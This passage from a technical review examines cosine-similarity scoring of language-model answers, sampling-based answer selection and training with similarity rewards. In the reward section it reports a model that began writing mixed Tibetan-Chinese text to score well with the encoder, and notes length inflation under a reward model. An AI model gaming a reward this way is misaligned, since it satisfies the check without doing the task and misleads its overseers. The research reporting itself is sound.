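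Length therefore explains part of the lead, but the check can't show how much of it would remain if the rewrites were as short as the originals. About 17% of the rewrites also exceeded the encoder's input limit, so the encoder didn't process their endings. Nobody checked by hand how many of the rewrites were faithful.

FOF-Bench is a stress test that shows whether a wrong fact in one text affects the similarity more than new wording in another. The 99.58% shouldn't be read as a false-positive rate for scoring answers, because a model that hasn't seen the reference answer will seldom reproduce a long one almost word for word with a single fact changed.

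### An audit of shipped thresholds

Frias tested software that already makes decisions with a fixed cosine threshold. One program accepts a rewritten instruction as having the same meaning as the original if their similarity is at least 0.60. It accepted all 56 rewrites that had changed the meaning. In one, an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, and the similarity was 0.9608.

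The program also accepted all 15 faithful versions, so Youden's J was 0. A higher threshold would hardly have helped. Even when Frias used the test texts to choose the best threshold, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58, which is a J of 0.16. The hardest changes to detect were from "must" to "should" and from one quantity to another. On the separately written half of the test, their AUROCs were 0.125 and 0.067, so the altered versions usually scored higher than the faithful ones. For negation, the AUROC was 0.44, close to guessing.

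Another of the programs is the answer scorer in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. By default, it accepts an answer with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the reference. Frias ran it with nine encoder configurations (seven encoders, two of them with two settings each). Depending on the configuration, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. It accepted correct answers 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones (J between 0.025 and 0.175).

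This is the most direct evidence on the false-positive rate of a cosine threshold in actual use, but the test was small. Frias's main set has 80 pairs of texts, with ten of each kind for each of two tasks. One language model generated them in a similar style, mostly as short software or clinical instructions, and one person labeled them. They aren't responses to benchmark questions, and another set could easily give different rates. These limitations are less likely to explain the very low values of J, since they appeared with every configuration.

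### Results with word overlap held equal

The main set was designed to separate meaning from wording. For each original text it has four variants, as in this invented example for "Lock the door at night":

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Lock the door every night | Secure the entrance after dark |
| Opposite meaning | Unlock the door at night | Leave the entrance open after dark |

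People who write test cases by hand tend to produce only two kinds, false versions that change one word and true versions that rephrase the whole sentence. When Frias compared only these two kinds, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder configuration and task, and never above 0.04. The encoders seemed to rate the false versions as closer in meaning to the original than the true ones.

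The same configurations performed very differently when the texts had similar word overlap, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.815. On reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two strongest encoders had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. They often distinguished a word that changes the instruction, such as "unlock", from one that doesn't, such as "every".

These figures have wide margins of error. The 95% interval for the best one, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Frias picked the two strongest encoders after seeing the results, which tends to make them look better than they are. Several other encoders performed close to chance, including the one in the program that accepted all 56 altered instructions.

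Even so, the comparison changes how to read FOF-Bench, which has the same imbalance as a hand-written test because it pairs false near-copies with true rewrites. Its AUROC of 0.007 is about what Frias found with the unbalanced pairs. Some of the failure to separate true texts from false ones on such tests comes from how the texts were chosen.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, also kept the amount of editing equal by inserting either "not" or a stray "a" or "the" (or the Dutch equivalents) into a sentence. On short Dutch descriptions of skills, a Dutch encoder moved the vector more for "not" than for the stray article, and the two sets of similarities overlapped by only 2%. FastText, an older method, moved the vector more for the article.

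When a model wrote the wrong answers, the balanced comparison may be the better guide to real answer scoring. A model writes its right and wrong answers in much the same style, so both may share about as many words with the reference. Nananukul and Kejriwal's AUROC of 0.871, measured on real medical responses, fits that view.

Other wrong answers stay very close to the truth in topic and wording. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, compared answers with the source documents they were supposed to rely on. When the false answers came from other questions, a score that combined embeddings with two related measures rejected 96% of them and none of the faithful answers. When ChatGPT wrote false answers to the same questions, a cosine threshold strict enough to reject about 95% of them also rejected every faithful answer. A source document is longer and less specific than a gold answer, so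 this result may not fully apply to comparisons with gold answers. But it suggests that testing with randomly swapped answers makes embeddings look much better than they are.

### One threshold for different texts

An encoder can put correct answers above wrong ones in every group of similar texts and still fail with a single threshold. In this invented example, the groups differ in how many words the answers share with the reference:

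| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Threshold that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many shared words | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Few shared words | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

No single threshold works for all four answers, because the wrong answer with many shared words (first row) scores higher than the correct answer with few shared words (second row). A threshold of 0.65 would accept that wrong answer, and a threshold of 0.95 would reject that correct one.

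In Frias's audit, the best threshold for texts with many shared words differed from the best one for texts with few by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Using one threshold for both groups instead of the best one for each lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. Frias also tested five thresholds found in existing software, from 0.30 to 0.95, with every configuration on both tasks. Median balanced accuracy was 0.525 (a J of 0.05), and it never exceeded 0.70 (a J of 0.40).

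Changing the encoder also changes the scale, as Tacheny's figures for a cosine of 0.8 showed. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), random pairs of questions had an average similarity of about 0 with the MiniLM encoder and between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base. A threshold of 0.55 that was reasonable with MiniLM would accept nearly any pair with gte-base.

Thresholds also vary with the subject and the length of the text. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, used cosine distance to check whether text agreed with a collection of documents. The best threshold was 0.20 for answers about US federal regulations, 0.42 for pairs of sentences from books, and 0.494 for whole books. The threshold for whole books barely worked, because it had to separate one book at 0.494 from another at 0.495. Kersting and colleagues were promoting a rival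 score, but their thresholds vary as one would expect from the other studies.

A tester can use human-labeled answers to set a separate threshold for each encoder and each kind of text. This deals with differences in scale, but it doesn't help when one batch contains both close copies and free rewrites, unless the tester also sorts the answers by word overlap.

### Training on altered facts

One possible repair is to train the encoder on the errors it misses. Adeola trained F2LLM-v2-80M on 66,610 FOF-Bench items, using the contrastive method that most encoders use, with the near-copy as a wrong match for each original. The result, FOF-80M, changed the average similarities as intended:

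| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the faithful rewrite | 0.8269 | 0.9823 |
| Similarity to the altered near-copy | 0.9919 | 0.9495 |
| Items with the faithful rewrite closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |

After training, the faithful rewrites have a higher average score than the near-copies. But the near-copy still scores higher in about 71% of the items, so choosing at random would do better on this benchmark. A minority of items with large improvements pulled the average up. Training moved 98.5% of the items in the right direction, but usually not far enough to reverse the order.

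The training also made the embeddings worse on other datasets. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the embeddings fell from 71% to 53%. The average similarity of contradictory pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.80, so a threshold of 0.8, which used to exclude most of them, would now accept many. On news summaries, the correlation between the score and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

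According to Adeola, FOF-80M learned to penalize missing information because every faithful rewrite in its training data kept all the facts. The score for a football summary that experts rated fully consistent dropped from 0.91 to 0.45 because the summary left out details of the article. This also causes a problem for answer scoring. Under Bulian and colleagues' definition, a good response may add relevant detail to the reference answer, but an encoder trained to give high scores only when both texts contain the same facts would penalize that detail.

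The opposite error also occurred. The score for a summary with the right football players but false claims about drug use rose from 0.41 to 0.89, apparently because the names matched. These are single examples, but they show that the encoder had not simply learned to score factual accuracy.

Truong and colleagues had more success with a narrower aim, which was to train MPNet to keep a sentence close to hedged versions of it and move it away from negated ones. They used a language model to write both kinds of variant for about 31,000 sentences. After training, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and a sentence calling it a hoax fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to a sentence expressing no doubt rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

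NevIR, a search benchmark about negation, requires the encoder to rank two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries. After training, the encoder's score rose from 8% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its performance on ordinary search fell from 43.1 to 35.8, although its average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. The training may not help with a change from "must" to "should", because it trains the encoder to place a weakened claim close to the original.

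In *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, training an encoder on keywords from image captions raised its score on caption search from 79 to 89, but its score on video-title search fell from 70 to 62. The paper calls this kind of trade-off the granularity dilemma. On a search for the second season of a particular show, the trained encoder could give too much weight to "season 2" and too little to the show's name.

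The three studies used different data and had different aims, but in all of them the encoders that got better at detecting details got worse at other tasks. These encoders were fairly small, so a larger one might do well at both. A tester who only scores answers might also accept worse performance at search. Worse performance at entailment is harder to accept, because scoring a response is close to deciding whether it implies the reference answer.

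### Other encoders and inference models

The encoders in the audit differed a lot, but switching to a stronger one did not fix the problem in Frias's test. Frias put one of the two strongest into the program that checks rewritten instructions and tested it on texts from a separate writing session. It scored 0.433, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The encoder could separate reversals from paraphrases when word overlap was equal, but in these texts the altered versions were usually closer in wording to the originals than the faithful versions were.

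Frias then tried to correct for wording with a formula that combined cosine similarity and the Jaccard index, and recorded a prediction beforehand that it would succeed. Frias fitted the formula to the main set of 80 pairs, then tested it unchanged on both sets of altered instructions. It scored 0.750 on the first set, which alone would have suggested that it worked, but 0.533 on the separately written set. The correction didn't suit both sets because the relation between wording and meaning differed between them.

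An inference model's AUROC also fell, from 0.831 on the first set to 0.533 on the second. The second set had only 40 texts, and the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may be moderately useful or no use at all.

Sinha's test of ChatGPT's false answers gives a clearer comparison. The thresholds for the first three methods in this table aimed to reject 95% of the false answers, while the judge simply gave its verdict:

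| Method | False answers accepted | Faithful answers rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 5% | 100% | −0.05 |
| Cross-encoder | 5% | 99% | −0.04 |
| Two inference models combined | 7% | 57% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 33% | 7% | 0.60 |

The 95% target is demanding and could make embeddings look worse than they are. Sinha therefore estimated the result at a threshold that rejected only 67% of the false answers, the same share the judge rejected. Embeddings would still reject about 78% of the faithful answers, so J would remain below zero.

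The combined inference models did much better than embeddings but still rejected more than half of the faithful answers. A single older inference model did no better than embeddings. Balamurali and Cheng's inference model had a J of about 0.7, but it compared short answers with gold answers and was also given the question. Inference models therefore improve on embeddings for some answers, but a tester can't assume that one will work on longer or differently written text.

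### A more decisive test

Most of this evidence comes from deliberately difficult texts, or from comparisons with something other than a gold answer. A better test would use real responses from current models to questions with reliable gold answers. People would label each response as right or wrong and note the kind of error, such as a changed number, name, negation or qualification. The study would report both error rates for each kind, at different levels of word overlap and for answers of similar length.

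The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of responses. Researchers would need to set the threshold on one group of questions and apply it unchanged to questions other people wrote. They would also need to include large recent encoders, a simple measure of word overlap, and a grader that sees the question. Otherwise a good result might only show that the wrong answers used different words.

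Estimating a false-positive rate of about 20% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 700 wrong answers for each kind of error and each level of overlap. That is far more than Frias had, but a large benchmark could supply them. If the error rates stayed low and steady across these groups, a cosine threshold would be a reasonable test of correctness for that kind of question. If the false-positive rate rose with word overlap, as the audit suggests, a high cosine score would be the weakest evidence of correctness for answers that share the most words with the reference.

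## How each loss picks one answer from many samples

A system that samples several responses to a question can choose which to return by comparing them with one another, using either exact match or cosine distance. The two methods can select different answers from the same samples.

### Minimum Bayes risk

Minimum Bayes risk is a general rule for making this choice. A loss measures how bad it would be to return answer a if the right answer were y. Since y is unknown, the system treats the model's own responses as possible right answers, weighted by how often the model gives them. The risk of a is its expected loss under those weights, and the rule returns the answer with the lowest risk. A model can produce far too many responses to add up, so in practice the system draws n samples, y₁ to yₙ, and takes an average:

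risk(a) ≈ (1/n) Σ loss(a, yᵢ)

The candidates usually come from the same samples as the comparison set, but they don't have to. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain that the comparison set should cover the full range of what the model might write, while the candidates can be a smaller set of better responses. They also show that several methods with other names follow this selection rule. These include self-consistency and a method that takes responses from several models and returns the one whose embedding is, on average, most similar to the rest.

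### The answer each loss selects

Let p(a) be the share of samples that give answer a. The 0-1 loss of a is 0 against those samples and 1 against all the others, so:

risk(a) = 1 − p(a)

Under 0-1 loss, the most frequent answer has the lowest risk, so the rule reduces to majority voting, also called self-consistency. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which a program extracts the final answer from each response and normalizes it before counting. If the program treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers, it splits the votes for a single value between them.

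For cosine distance, let each sample have an embedding uᵢ of length 1, and let m be the mean of these vectors. The loss of a candidate vector a, also of length 1, is 1 − a · uᵢ, and the average is:

risk(a) = (1/n) Σ (1 − a · uᵢ) = 1 − a · m

The product a · m is largest when a points in the same direction as m. Tomov and colleagues prove both results and show that the lowest possible cosine risk is 1 − ‖m‖, where ‖m‖ is the length of the mean vector. That length is 1 if all the samples point the same way and shrinks as they spread out. If they cancel out completely, m is zero and every answer has the same risk.

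The system returns the sample at the smallest angle to m, because usually no sample points exactly along m and the system can't simply turn a vector back into text. This choice takes one comparison per sample, whereas most other similarity scores require a comparison for every pair of samples.

### Two examples in a plane

In this invented example, ten samples contain three different strings, whose embeddings lie at 0°, 40° and 50° in a plane:

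| Direction | Samples | 0-1 risk | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 40° | 3 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| 50° | 3 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The vote selects the answer at 0°. The mean vector points at about 27°, so cosine distance selects the answer at 40°, which is about 13° from the mean vector.

The better choice depends on what the strings mean. If the answers at 40° and 50° are two wordings of the same claim, six of the ten samples agree on it, and the vote missed that majority because it counted the two wordings separately. If they are two different years, cosine distance has selected an answer that only three samples gave, because another answer happened to lie nearby.

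In a second invented example, four samples are paraphrases of the correct answer and two are copies of the same wrong string:

| Direction | Correct? | Samples | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | yes | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10° | yes | 1 | 0.77 |
| 20° | yes | 1 | 0.82 |
| 30° | yes | 1 | 0.85 |
| 80° | no | 2 | 0.61 |

The vote selects the wrong string because it is the only one that appears twice. Cosine distance selects the paraphrase at 30°. Without the two wrong samples, the mean would point at 15° and the paraphrases at 10° and 20° would tie, so the wrong samples changed which paraphrase cosine distance selects.

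Cosine distance succeeds here because the wrong string is far from the paraphrases. If the wrong string lay at 15°, as an answer with one altered fact might, the mean would point at it and both methods would select it. Bertsch and colleagues cite a similar problem in machine translation, where selecting translations with COMET, a trained quality score, led to more errors in names and numbers because the score was insensitive to them.

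A grader could avoid both failures by grouping responses that mean the same thing and counting votes. It would count four votes for the correct answer and two for the wrong one, regardless of their embeddings. The drawback is that comparing every pair of six samples takes 15 judgments.

### Compromises between groups

Choosing by average similarity can also favour a response that lies between two groups of samples and fits neither. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer with a faulty router. The prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. This method selected a response that mixed the two, because it was a little similar to all the samples.

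To measure how common this is, they built 3,000 sets of responses, each mixing different kinds, such as lists and paragraphs, or questions and statements. They checked whether the selected response was also the best choice among responses of its own kind. It was in 36% of cases when similarity was measured with BERTScore, and in 48% with BLEURT, a score trained on human ratings. Averaging cosine similarities creates the same pull towards the middle, although neither BERTScore nor BLEURT compares one vector per text.

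One remedy is to group the responses first and choose within a group. This and two related changes considerably increased how often the selected response was the best of its kind. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended instructions, these changes raised the selected responses' win rate against GPT-4o's by up to 13.7 percentage points.

### Embedding-Based Agreement

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) use clustering to extend self-consistency to open-ended tasks in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*. Their method, Embedding-Based Agreement, has three steps:

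1. The system samples several responses and embeds each one.
2. It groups nearby embeddings, choosing the number of groups that gives the clearest separation.
3. It returns the response closest to the mean of the largest group.

In the first invented example, this method would pick the same answer as the vote. Identical strings have identical embeddings, so the samples separate most clearly into three groups, the largest of which is at 0°. In the second example, it would put the four paraphrases in one group and the two wrong copies in another, then return one of the two middle paraphrases, so the wrong answers would no longer affect the choice.

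Ontalvilla and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500 (500 competition problems), on HumanEval (short programming tasks scored by unit tests) and on summaries of 1,000 news articles. The responses came from Llama and Qwen models of two sizes each. On MATH-500, they embedded either the whole response, including its reasoning, or only the final answer. These are the accuracies with the largest number of samples for which the paper gives all the figures:

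| Model | Samples | Random choice | Clustering, whole responses | Clustering, final answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 256 | 52.8% | 63.9% | 69.2% | 71.9% |
| Llama 70B | 256 | 70.0% | 78.8% | 81.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 8B | 128 | 84.5% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 128 | 86.6% | 91.6% | 93.0% | 93.2% |

The paper reports gains of up to 17 points over random choice in mathematics. Only the final-answer version comes close, with a gain of 16.4 points for Llama 8B. Embedding whole responses gains at most about 12 points, probably because two solutions with the same answer can differ a lot in their reasoning.

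For three of the four models, clustering final answers came within a point of voting on them. For both 8B models, clustering did slightly better than voting when there were only four samples. Ties are common with so few votes, and embeddings may help break them. With many samples, voting was at least as good and didn't need an encoder.

The case for clustering therefore depends on tasks where a vote is impractical, and the gains there were smaller. On HumanEval, both 8B models gained between four and five points. Llama 70B gained about two points with 64 samples, but less than one with 256. On the news summaries, the gain was at most 0.8 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and Qwen 32B gained nothing. Word overlap gives little credit for paraphrases, so it may understate the improvement, but summarization, the most open-ended of the three tasks, still provides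 the weakest evidence for the method.

Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried the mean of all the embeddings, without clustering. For Llama 8B on MATH-500, this did as well as clustering. For Qwen 8B, it reached only 85.3% with 256 samples, compared with 89.9% for clustering and 84.5% for a random choice. Returning the response farthest from the mean lowered accuracy to 30% for Llama and 75% for Qwen, so a response's position gives some information about whether it is right.

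Another option is to show the model all of its own responses and ask which is most consistent with the rest. In mathematics with eight samples, this did about as well as clustering. With enough samples, the responses exceed the amount of text the model can process at once.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Self-consistency rests on the premise that many routes lead to the correct answer "while errors diverge" (*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, 2026). Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, each gets 20%, and a vote over many samples will almost always be right. If its errors are all the same wrong answer, that answer gets 60%, and the vote will almost always be wrong, while a single random sample would still be right 40% of the time.

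Disagreement among samples is more informative about a model's errors than agreement is. Tomov and colleagues prove that when a question has one true answer, the minimum risk can't exceed the samples' average loss against that answer. If the most frequent answer has 40% of the samples, at least 60% of them must be wrong. But if every sample agrees, the minimum risk is zero, whether the model is always right or always makes the same mistake.

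On hard questions, an answer is often wrong even when a large majority of samples agree on it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, in sets of 50, that students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. It was also slightly more accurate overall, at 52% against 48%, so the larger model's greater consistency was not evidence that it knew more.

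The students used different prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison using known model versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again matched each other more often but were no more accurate.

Models trained to reason before answering are more accurate, but their errors can be even more alike. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by switching reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models. He measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question were identical. If three of five wrong samples give one answer and the other two each give a different one, that chance is:

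(3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3

Reasoning raised it on all five benchmarks for both models, including from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so the increase could have come from a change in which questions they missed. But it remained in all nine comparisons that had enough questions the model got wrong several times both with and without reasoning.

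In a wider comparison of eight models on MATH-500, a vote over eight samples still removed about a quarter of the errors that a single sample would make, with or without reasoning. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike, but it also left fewer questions on which most samples were wrong.

Methods that detect errors by looking for disagreement among samples can fail when the samples agree on a wrong answer. Althoubi cites a study by Tan and colleagues (2025) of cases in which all 15 samples gave wrong answers with the same meaning. A detector based on the spread of meanings had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 on errors where the samples differed.

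Using several models doesn't necessarily make the errors independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the models was right.

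Drawing more samples also doesn't correct an error that the samples share. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on how far the selected answer falls short of the best one, for similarity scores that, like cosine similarity, are products of two embeddings. The bound has two main parts. The first comes from sampling, and drawing four times as many samples roughly halves it. The second depends on how far the model's responses differ from what people would write, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce it. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) gives the example of a model that tends to write sentences that are too short, so the most typical of its sentences will be too short as well.

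### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, the part that is consistent, and variance, the part that changes from sample to sample. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this division in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out whether language models fail in the same way each time or unpredictably. They draw at least 30 samples per question in most tests.

Under 0-1 loss, the bias is 0 if the most frequent answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The variance is the share of samples that differ from the most frequent answer. Suppose a question has two options, and a model chooses A in seven samples out of ten and B in three. The variance is 0.3 whichever option is right:

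| Right answer | Bias | Variance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

Under 0-1 loss, variance adds errors when the most frequent answer is right and removes them when it is wrong. With more than two options, a sample that differs from a wrong most frequent answer reduces the error only if the sample is right. Because variance raises the error on some questions and lowers it on others, Hägele and colleagues can't add up bias and variance across a benchmark with this loss. For their main results they use measures based on probabilities, in which bias and variance always sum to the total error.

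On multiple-choice questions and coding tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Combining samples reduces this variance. For example, averaging o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions over groups of samples made the variance inversely proportional to the group size, while the bias stayed the same.

These calculations require a target. Hägele and colleagues also asked models questions about AI safety with the answer options removed, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They embedded 30 answers to each question and computed the average squared distance from the mean embedding. This measures variance but not bias, which they call "not well-defined" for such answers.

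For embeddings of length 1, this variance is closely related to the minimum cosine risk, since both depend only on the length of the mean vector:

variance = 1 − ‖m‖²

minimum cosine risk = 1 − ‖m‖

In the first invented example, ‖m‖ is 0.925, so the variance is 0.145 and the minimum risk is 0.075. The variance alone can't identify errors, because it is zero for ten copies of a wrong answer and above zero for ten correct paraphrases with different embeddings. A reference answer with embedding g would supply the missing bias, which is the squared distance between m and g. Adding the variance to this bias gives the average squared distance from g. But the bias would measure distance from one particular text, so it would have the usual problems of a cosine score with paraphrases and altered facts.

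## What happens when a model is trained on the score

Training on the score adjusts the model, so a scorer's errors can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Choosing the best of several samples uses a similar comparison but leaves the model unchanged.

### Training by group comparison

Most of the studies below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats three steps:

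1. The model writes several answers to the same question, usually between four and eight.
2. A scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, define it as:

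advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The four responses to the Berlin Wall question can serve as a group. These are their advantages under exact match and under cosine similarity, with the same invented vectors as before:

| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Advantage | Cosine similarity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | yes | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 0.80 | −1.60 |
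| nineteen eighty-nine | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 1988 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

Training on exact match discourages two correct answers along with the wrong one, so the model learns to reply with the bare year, and its answers become less varied but no less accurate. Training on cosine similarity encourages the wrong year and strongly discourages the correct sentence.

Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. Training therefore avoids the problem that a cosine similarity of 0.8 means different things with different encoders. But the division magnifies small differences. Similarities of 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94 give the same advantages as 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, even if the gaps between them are only noise.

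### Groups with identical scores

If every answer in a group scores 0, or every answer scores 1, each score equals the group's average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A graded score can still rank the answers in such a group. If exact match rejects four answers whose token F1 scores are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, their advantages under F1 are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first answer more likely, which helps only if sharing more words with the gold answer is a step towards getting it right.

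All-zero groups are common when questions are hard and groups are small. If each answer has a 1% chance of matching, a group of four contains no match 96% of the time, and a group of 128 contains none 28% of the time. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a run with groups of four in which the exact-match reward stayed at 0 for several hundred steps. After a switch to token F1, the average reward was 0.23 by the fifth step.

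The same thing can happen when a language model does the scoring. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared several ways of turning a judge's marks into rewards, using 6,000 medical answers in 1,000 groups. A pass-or-fail rule rewarded only 21 answers, so the model being trained could have learned from at most 21 of the groups. A reward proportional to the marks was above zero for 62% of the answers.

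### Cosine similarity as a reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on translation between Tibetan and Chinese and on writing Tibetan headlines. They first trained it to imitate 5,000 reference texts, so that it could produce usable Tibetan, and then used the remaining data for group comparison. The reward was based on the cosine similarity s between the model's text and the reference, with a floor τ:

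reward = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

With a floor of 0.5, for example, a similarity of 0.75 earns a reward of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues set the floor at roughly the model's quality after the first stage, so that weak outputs would earn no reward.

The table compares the model after each stage with one trained by imitation on all the data. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure word overlap with the reference.

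| Measure | After 5,000 examples | After cosine training | Imitation on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation, cosine similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines, cosine similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |

For translation, cosine training improved on the first stage but did worse than full imitation on every measure, including cosine similarity. GPT-5.2, as judge, also chose the imitation model's translations over the cosine-trained model's, by 59% to 34%. For headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, it chose the cosine-trained model's output by 51% to 35%.

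After translation training, the cosine-trained model also kept more of its ability in Chinese, scoring 47.0 on a reading test against 41.8 for the imitation model. Zhang and colleagues credit the semantic reward, but the imitation model was trained for three passes over the data instead of one, at a learning rate 40 times as high. Those differences could explain some or all of the gap.

The cosine reward also needed a second rule. The encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so a text that mixes them can score well, and the model began to write mixed text. Zhang and colleagues added 1 point for output in a single language, alongside a similarity reward worth at most 1.5. When the reward combined BLEU and cosine similarity, removing the language rule cut the final similarity from 0.618 to 0.231. They didn't report a run on cosine similarity alone, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

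In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Italian medical-school entrance questions. They scored the chosen option by exact match and the explanation, which has no fixed form, by cosine similarity. They subtracted the explanation's similarity to an average explanation from that second score, so that generic text would score low.

Three language models rated the explanations. Their ratings imply that the cosine-trained model's explanations would win about 57% of comparisons with those of a model trained with ROUGE-L, and about 60% with those of one trained with a language-model judge. All three trained models had an accuracy of 58.0% or 58.1%. The cosine reward seems to have improved the explanations without affecting the answers, though there was no run with exact match alone to confirm this.

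### Rewards for long answers

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared four rewards on open-ended questions and instructions whose answers average 185 words. Two, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, measure similarity to a reference answer. The third is a three-billion-parameter reward model that rates a response without a reference. The fourth is PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model that reads the reference and the response together. Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 examples rated for quality from 1 to 5.

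GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers on the same scale:

| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| Large reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse. The reference answers may be partly responsible, since some came from Reddit or an older language model, and training the models to imitate the references lowered their ratings to about 2.6. But training on PrefBERT, which used the same references, raised the ratings. PrefBERT had learned which differences from a reference matter to a reader, while general similarity scores don't separate these from unimportant differences. The large reward model's slight lead may be inflated, because training on it led models to write long answers,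 which GPT-4 tends to rate more highly.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a similar result with a different training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The task was to reconstruct a text from a model's internal activity. Choosing the pairs by BERTScore made the reconstructions preserve slightly less of the original's gist and detail. Choosing them by a judge's marks for gist or detail improved both but lowered BERTScore.

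### Exact match against partial credit

Jayadas and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards: exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a minimum reward of 0.1 for any well-formed answer. They trained the model three times with each reward, using groups of five and a different random seed each time. The table gives average exact-match accuracy on seven benchmarks for the best version of the model in the first 180 steps of each run. Before training, the model scored 9.2%.

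| Reward | Average accuracy | Range over three runs | Multi-step questions left unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1% | 24.9% to 30.1% | 22.8% |
| Token F1 | 30.5% | 28.3% to 31.8% | 12.7% |
| Token F1 with minimum | 30.7% | 29.2% to 32.2% | 5.0% |

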